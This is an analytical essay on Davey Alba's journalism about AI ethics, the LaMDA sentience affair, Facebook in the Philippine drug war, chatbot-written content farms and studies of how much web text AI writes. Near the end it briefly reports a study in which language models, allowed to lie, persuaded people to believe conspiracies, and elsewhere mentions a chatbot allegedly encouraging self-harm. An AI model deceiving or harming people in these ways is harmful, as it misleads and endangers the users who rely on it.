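These people knew the subject well. The former employees had seen Google's ethics work from inside and no longer depended on the company for their jobs. Moorosi explained why reviewers become unpopular: "you were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready". AI ethicists had also anticipated the LaMDA affair. According to a line above Tiku's article, they had warned Google not to impersonate humans.

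In July, Bender told Alba that companies were wrong to present chatbots as "everything machines", and asked why one system should handle both Florida's weather and doses of medicine. Progress since then has made it less doubtful that one system could do so many jobs. But Bender gives a better reason for concern in a note on her website, where she says a machine for everything is effectively impossible to evaluate.

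Gebru and Mitchell were independent of Google but not necessarily neutral about it. Google had dismissed them both, so they had every reason to think badly of its later decisions, even if they were right about them. The stories disclose some of these connections and omit others. Alba and Love identified DAIR as Gebru's institute in April, but Alba did not in July, and she did not mention in 2022 or 2023 that Bender had co-written the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google. A reader of the July story would probably have assumed that Bender and Hanna were unconnected sources. A month later the two published a joint article in Scientific American headlined "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype".

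Edelson's expertise was further from the subject. NYU's *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked* describes Edelson as a computer scientist and misinformation researcher, but Alba asked about criminal justice in 2022 and data workers in 2023. Reporters on deadline naturally call people who answer and speak clearly, and Alba was not the only one to call Bender, whose list of appearances has hundreds of items, including three more of Alba's stories from 2023 and 2024.

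None of the twelve appears as a specialist in controlling advanced AI, or as someone who thinks AI sentience deserves serious study. Readers learn what ethics researchers think of those concerns without hearing anybody defend them. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 Nature editorial that dismissed talk of an AI "doomsday", offers the kind of defence they missed, arguing that even a small chance of an enormous harm deserves investigation.

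### Do distant risks distract from present ones?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi test the distraction claim, citing Hanna and Bender's Scientific American article as a source of it. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks.

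As expected, the alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points.

The critics' best result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from chance. Across the conditions, participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

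This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about Alba's story, because Hoes and Gilardi tested stories about extinction, not sentience, and measured opinions straight after a brief exposure. Gebru's complaint was about what people spent a weekend discussing, and airtime and legislators' hours are limited even if a reader can worry about two things at once. The experiments also did not test Bender's argument about blame, which would require asking people whom they held responsible for an AI system's mistake. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes carefully concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats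 the claim of distraction as simply untrue, which the experiments do not show.

Bender's own list also complicates the claim. In the four weeks after the Post's story, she appeared on the BBC, Al Jazeera and American public radio, and wrote about LaMDA for The Guardian. The fuss over sentience gave ethics researchers a larger audience than they would have had that month, although they had to spend part of that time explaining that a chatbot was not alive. It also gave Alba an occasion to write about COMPAS and content moderators.

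### How other journalists covered the same dangers

Alba's angle on Lemoine was common. The day before her story appeared, Kahn's (2022) *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* also reported that experts rejected the claim and saw bigger problems in the field. Vice's *Google’s AI Isn’t Sentient But It Is Biased and Terrible* quoted Whittaker as "clinically annoyed by this discourse". Malik's (2022) *Fantasy Fears and Real Issues* reproduces an Observer column under the headline "Forget sentience… the worry is that AI copies human bias".

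Research on AI coverage gives a different impression of the press as a whole. *WHO and artificial intelligence* distinguishes "strong" narratives, in which AI has human-like faculties or threatens humanity, from "weak" ones about specific applications, and describes academic and public debate as mostly engaging with the strong kind. Alba's examples of hiring software, photo labels and risk scores belong to the weak kind, so her stories departed from this general tendency, although they resembled much of the coverage of Lemoine.

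Her emphasis may also suit readers better, though what moves readers is a poor guide to which danger is greater. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They find that concern rises more when the subject is close to people's lives. Their examples are jobs, relationships and mental health, which are not quite the harms Alba stressed. They also work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy.

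### Sentience since 2022

Researchers still think Lemoine was wrong about LaMDA, or at least premature. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) cites a survey in which only 3.4 per cent of philosophers considered current AI systems sentient. But in another survey, two thirds of academic consciousness researchers believed machines could become sentient, and several theories of consciousness imply that this is a realistic possibility in the near term.

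AI companies have taken up the question too. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public, cites a report that Anthropic had hired an "AI welfare" researcher, who studies whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect. Bender's list, however, includes a 404 Media article from April 2026 about a Google DeepMind paper arguing that large language models will never be conscious.

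The experts' word "sideshow" was fair for one engineer's claim about LaMDA in 2022, but it is too dismissive of the broader question of AI consciousness, which companies and universities now pay people to study. Bender's worry about responsibility still applies. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes AI consciousness as a matter of active academic debate, but warns that granting AI protections too early could make it harder to intervene when a chatbot harms someone. One of its examples is a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a user towards self-harm.

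The argument about hidden workers also continues. In August 2025 The Guardian published an article on whether AI can suffer. The sociologist Casilli (2025) called it an "asinine fluff piece" in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*. Casilli demanded a serious investigation of "the real people behind AI" instead. On 11 September the newspaper published one about the thousands of people who train Google's AI, and quoted Casilli.

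## Records and counts: misinformation and machine-written content

When Alba writes about false information, she relies less on insiders and experts because she can often show readers the post or web page itself. A screenshot proves that somebody published a falsehood, but not that many people saw it or that it changed what they believed or did.

### Facebook and the Philippine drug war

Alba won her Livingston Award for *How Duterte Used Facebook To Fuel The Philippine Drug War*, which BuzzFeed News published in 2018. The story also won a Mirror Award for the best story on journalism in peril, according to The LaSallian. Rodrigo Duterte had become president of the Philippines in 2016 after promising to end drugs and crime quickly. Alba wrote that police, vigilantes and death squads had since killed more than 12,000 people. She argued that Facebook had become the only way most Filipinos got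 online, that Duterte's supporters had filled it with anger and lies, and that "lives are wrecked and people die as a result".

In 2013 Facebook began offering free access through a local phone carrier in the Philippines, while other mobile data stayed expensive. By 2018 it had 69 million users there, two thirds of the population and virtually everyone with an internet connection. Maria Ressa, who ran the news site Rappler, recalled that when she told Mark Zuckerberg 97 per cent of Filipinos online had an account, he asked, "What about the other 3%?"

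Alba had accounts of the manipulation from people who took part in it. Pompee La Viña, one of two men who claimed to have run Duterte's social media campaign, gave her a campaign strategy document with an instruction to "take every opportunity to stir this anger" against opponents. Sass Sasot, a pro-Duterte influencer, said that she and two others with huge followings used a chat group to discuss issues they wanted people to notice. These admissions are better evidence of coordination than an outsider's guess, but they are weaker evidence that Facebook won Duterte the election, because La Viña was taking credit for the victory and had reason to exaggerate his part.

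Alba also documented lies that spread on Facebook about Leila de Lima, a senator who opposed the drug war. In August 2016, stills from a pornographic video circulated there as pictures of her. False reports followed, and the authorities later jailed her on drug charges, which she disputed. Facebook said it had removed the images, but it stopped users from sharing links to the false reports only after her arrest. The sequence is damning for Facebook, but it doesn't show whether the government needed the public to believe the lies to arrest her.

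The link between Facebook and the killings is the hardest to establish. Duterte had promised at a campaign rally to dump drug dealers' bodies in Manila Bay, and he later promised pardons to police officers who killed in the drug war. Those are direct causes that did not depend on Facebook. Propaganda may have kept the public on his side. When photographs of one victim circulated, for example, two of the influencers suggested that a Mexican cartel was responsible, and thousands of comments followed. But Alba had no measure of whether Facebook made people more supportive of the killings. Such a measure would have been difficult to obtain because almost everyone online used Facebook, which left few people for comparison.

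Alba's best evidence of harm concerns one person, because there she could trace the harm from named people's posts to someone they had singled out. Jover Laurio, a law student, ran an anonymous blog against the administration. In September 2017 Sasot and another influencer, RJ Nieto, began a campaign to find out who wrote it, and Laurio eventually identified herself. BuzzFeed News read the messages she received afterward, including a threat to pour boiling water on her face. She moved to a safe house, and supporters helped her hire bodyguards.

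Like Alba's later stories about Google, the feature describes a company that expands quickly, hears warnings from people who know the local dangers, and acts too late. Clarissa David, who studied political communication at the University of the Philippines, said, "The solutions have to come from the platform." Facebook accepted part of the criticism and said it had been "too idealistic" about how people would use its connections. A reader could reasonably object that this frame puts a technology company near the centre of a story about a state killing its citizens. But Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When the Government Uses Facebook as a Weapon?* (2017) had already covered the same subject with a similar emphasis.

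Political fights continued on Facebook after Duterte left office. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the reporter Cristina Chi found at least 200 accounts and pages posting identical messages that called his arrest a "kidnapping" in the hours before he was flown to The Hague to face the International Criminal Court. Human rights advocates and the court's prosecutor had by then put the number of dead at about 30,000. Chi could count the copied posts within a day, but it would have taken her far longer to find out whether they changed anyone's opinion of Duterte.

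### The pandemic and the harassment of 2020

In 2020, Alba was covering the pandemic for The New York Times. After President Trump suggested at a televised briefing that disinfectants and ultraviolet light might treat the coronavirus inside the body, she and her colleague Sheera Frenkel looked at what spread online, "trying to see whether people actually believed" the claims and whether the claims did real harm. She described the work in an interview with the Committee to Protect Journalists, *NY Times reporter Davey Alba on covering COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2020).

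Alba had noticed people replying to posts about Trump's remarks with an illustrated video of a catheter that would shine ultraviolet light inside a patient's airway, apparently to argue that he was right. This is some evidence that they believed him, though people also share things to defend a politician they like. She asked several social networks whether the video broke their rules on virus misinformation, and YouTube took it down.

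Far-right websites accused her of censorship. Strangers sent abuse by email, on Instagram and through her website, much of it racist or sexist, and some told her to go back to the Philippines. Most of the articles attacking her called her a man, even though they embedded tweets that showed her photograph. She had faced organised harassment once before, after the Duterte story, when some readers took her for a Filipino-American who did not understand the country. In 2020 she blocked many of her attackers until new accounts accused her of refusing to hear other views. She then switched to muting them, which they could not see.

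When critics accused her of censorship, Alba replied that she could only ask, and that the companies "make their own decisions". The video would probably have stayed up longer if she hadn't asked, so her critics were right that her question had an effect. But YouTube wrote and applied the rules. Reporters often change what they are reporting on when they ask a company about specific content, and this happened to Alba again when she wrote about AI.

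### The 49 content farms

On 1 May 2023 Bloomberg reported that chatbots were writing content for dozens of websites that posed as news outlets. The fullest reprint, in the Bangkok Post, has no byline, but Media Survey's *AI Chatbots Have Been Used to Create Dozens of News Content Farms* (2023) credits the story to Alba. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had found 49 of the sites, and Bloomberg reviewed the list independently. Most appeared to be content farms, which publish large amounts of cheaply produced text to earn advertising money. None of the sites disclosed that a chatbot had written their articles, whereas the people who received Bard's false answers and ChatGPT's biased ones, which Alba had also covered, knew they were using a chatbot.

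NewsGuard found the sites by searching for phrases that chatbots produce when they refuse or fail, such as "as an AI language model" (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023, *Rise of the Newsbots*). All 49 sites had published at least one such phrase. The analysts then looked for similar phrases elsewhere on each site and ran articles through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

An error message in an article is nearly conclusive evidence that AI wrote it. The claim that AI wrote most or all of a site rests more heavily on GPTZero, for which NewsGuard gave no error rate. Of the 29 sites that listed contact details, only two confirmed using AI, and one, a product review site, said it had only tried AI on old articles. After publication, someone from ScoopEarth, a celebrity site, insisted that people wrote everything there. The search also could not catch content farms that deleted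 their error messages, so 49 was a minimum.

The most alarming example came from CelebritiesDeaths.com, which published an article in April headlined "Biden dead. Harris acting President, address 9am". Alba's story lists the headline among the falsehoods that chatbots had generated. Sadeghi and Arvanitis add that the article went on to include the chatbot's apology that it could not complete the request because doing so would break OpenAI's rules on misleading content. Anyone who read past the opening would have known that something was wrong. The main problem across the sites was low-quality content, some of it false. Sadeghi and Arvanitis report that most of the sites did not spread misinformation, a finding missing from the Bangkok Post's version of the story.

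There was little evidence that the sites had an audience. ScoopEarth had a related Facebook page with 124,000 followers, while a finance site called FilthyLucre had no followers on its social media pages. Follower counts don't measure readership, and neither NewsGuard nor Bloomberg reported how many people visited the sites.

More than half the sites carried automatically placed advertisements, and Google's advertising technology served ads on about two dozen of the sites. Google said that AI-written text did not in itself break its rules, because the company judged the quality of content rather than how it was produced. After Bloomberg's inquiry, Google removed advertisements from some pages, and from whole sites where it found pervasive violations. Noah Giansiracusa, a data scientist at Bentley University, told Bloomberg that the scheme might not be new but had become easier, faster and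 cheaper.

His point has held up. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that it could identify more than 3,000 AI content farms. Part of the increase must come from a better search, since NewsGuard had switched from looking for stray error messages to using detection technology from Pangram Labs. NewsGuard also sells its data to advertisers, so it benefits if they worry about such sites.

### Sponsors, rumours and recipes

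In 2025, Alba worked on two Bloomberg investigations that relied on records and counts but were not mainly about AI. The September investigation used records from the federal emergency agency to examine rumours about disasters. The November one examined advertising on right-leaning YouTube podcasts and sorted 188 advertisers by theme. These sources can show which rumours officials knew about and who pays to reach an audience, but a reporter would have to ask disaster victims whether they acted on the rumours and listeners whether they trusted what they heard.

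Later that November, Alba returned to machine-written text in Fortune's *AI slop recipes are taking over the internet*, credited to her and Carmen Arroyo. They interviewed 22 independent food creators. One of them, Eb Gargano, said Google was showing home cooks AI summaries made from pieces of her recipes and other people's. A version of her Christmas cake called for baking a six-inch cake at 160°C for three to four hours. "You'd end up with charcoal!" she said. Traffic to her turkey recipe had fallen by 40 per cent in a year.

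Bloggers could lose income, and cooks could end up with a ruined dinner. Search Engine Land also raised a longer-term concern that if the people who test recipes give up, AI systems will learn from recipes that other AI systems wrote. Bloggers like Gargano could do little about the problem because Google had decided not to give publishers a new way to keep their pages out of AI search, as Alba and Love had reported in May.

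The fall in traffic is a record of what people did, so it is better evidence of an effect than anything in the content-farm story, but it does not identify the cause. A change in Google's rankings or a popular rival recipe could also have reduced Gargano's traffic, and people whose traffic has collapsed are more likely than others to talk to a reporter about it. The summary of the story in beSpacific's *AI Slop Recipes Are Taking Over the Internet* describes the recipes as only "potentially" ruining dinners. The headline of Tangermann's article, *Thanksgiving Dinner Headed for Tragedy as Disastrous AI Recipes Devour Internet*, omits that qualification.

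In June 2025, the marketing agency Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for more than 31,000 search terms. Its paper *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reports that a detector was highly confident that AI had written 4.5 per cent of the food articles, the lowest share of any category. This counts against the idea that AI recipe pages had taken over Google, but it doesn't address Gargano's complaint, which was about the summaries that Google itself writes and places above those pages.

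### Did machines outwrite people in 2026?

In December 2025, Alba wrote a prediction for Nieman Lab, a site about the future of journalism. It is the latest of her pieces considered here and her clearest first-person statement about AI. She predicted that in 2026 "AI-written content will outpace what humans produce", both in the "mainstream channels where people search, scroll, and learn" and in the spammy corners of the web. As in her stories about Google, she attributed this to a race between companies, which were subsidising almost free text and images to build habits and "lock in dominance before the bills come due". She expected this to spread the public's attention too thin.

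Alba's prediction about volume had more or less come true by the time she made it. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* samples 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and averages the results of three AI detectors. Articles written mostly by AI made up 49.6 per cent of new articles in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9 per cent in the last quarter, when Alba made her prediction, and 49.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. These differences are within the detectors' margin of error, so AI and human articles had been effectively tied for over a year.

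That tie can support opposite headlines. Graphite announced that AI now writes as many articles as people do, while Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) presented the same figures as a sign that the feared takeover had not happened. The difference is in the wording, as in Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment.

Other counts produce lower shares, mostly because they include other kinds of pages. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, looked at English-language pages of every kind and age. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers more than 5 million pages in several languages.

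| Study | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% (mostly AI) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in several languages, August 2026 | Nearly 25% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile, especially since the larger study found more AI text in English than in other languages. The results probably differ because the studies used different detectors and different thresholds for how much AI text a page needed before it counted.

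Detectors have improved since NewsGuard used GPTZero in 2023. Graphite's three detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT, and missed a similarly small share of the articles that Graphite had AI models write for the test. Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had rewritten, which are likely to be harder to classify. The Pew Research Center, which published Bestvater and colleagues' study, compared two detectors from the same company, which agreed on 96 per cent of pages. Much of that agreement was on the many pages that were obviously human. On a scale that discounts chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.61. Pew therefore trusts the totals more than the classification of any one page.

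These studies give little support to Alba's claim about mainstream channels, as most AI text is still in the spammy corners of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* finds AI text most common on the pages least central to the web's network of links, and least common on the most central. In Graphite's search study, AI had written 14 per cent of the articles that Google ranked and 7 per cent of those in first place.

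But those figures leave out much of what people read, including the social media feeds where they do the scrolling that Alba mentioned, the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, and chatbots' replies. Bestvater and colleagues note that about half of American adults use chatbots and 24 per cent do so every day. If every reply counts as content, Alba may well be right about 2026, though nobody has published a count that would settle the question. The studies also don't measure whether the content is true. Bloomberg itself was automating nearly a third of its articles by 2019, which did not make them misinformation.

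### From exposure to belief

Experiments show that machine-written text can change minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews studies that measured how far people agreed with a statement before and after they read AI-written text or talked to a chatbot. AI was at least as persuasive as people without special expertise. In one study, talking to an AI system shifted participants' beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for talking to another person.

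*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an even more worrying result in its title. The study set out to measure the most a model could do to promote false beliefs in conversation, including when it was allowed to lie. Models seem to persuade by producing a large amount of relevant evidence in reply to what a person says. A content farm's bland article about a celebrity's net worth doesn't respond to its readers this way, and people have to come across it first. The experiments are a better guide to the danger of chatbots set up to deceive than to the danger of the sites in Alba's 2023 story.

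Outside the laboratory, large effects have been difficult to find. Binghamton University summarises analyses conducted after an election that many people had expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) to disrupt. The analysts found no evidence that deepfakes had affected the result, though deepfakes did seem to have added to polarisation and the loss of trust. This does not prove that they had no effect on the result, especially when so many other things influence a vote, but it should make the most dramatic predictions seem less likely.

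AI can also help people check a false story, depending on which product they use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported on a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, using false narratives. Chatbots did better than traditional search engines, and the AI summaries above search results did worse. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, called chatbots with web access a "good way for users to start to investigate these issues". The summaries' poor results fit Gargano's complaint about her Christmas cake. At least one pro-Kremlin site had increased its output as propagandists took up generative AI.
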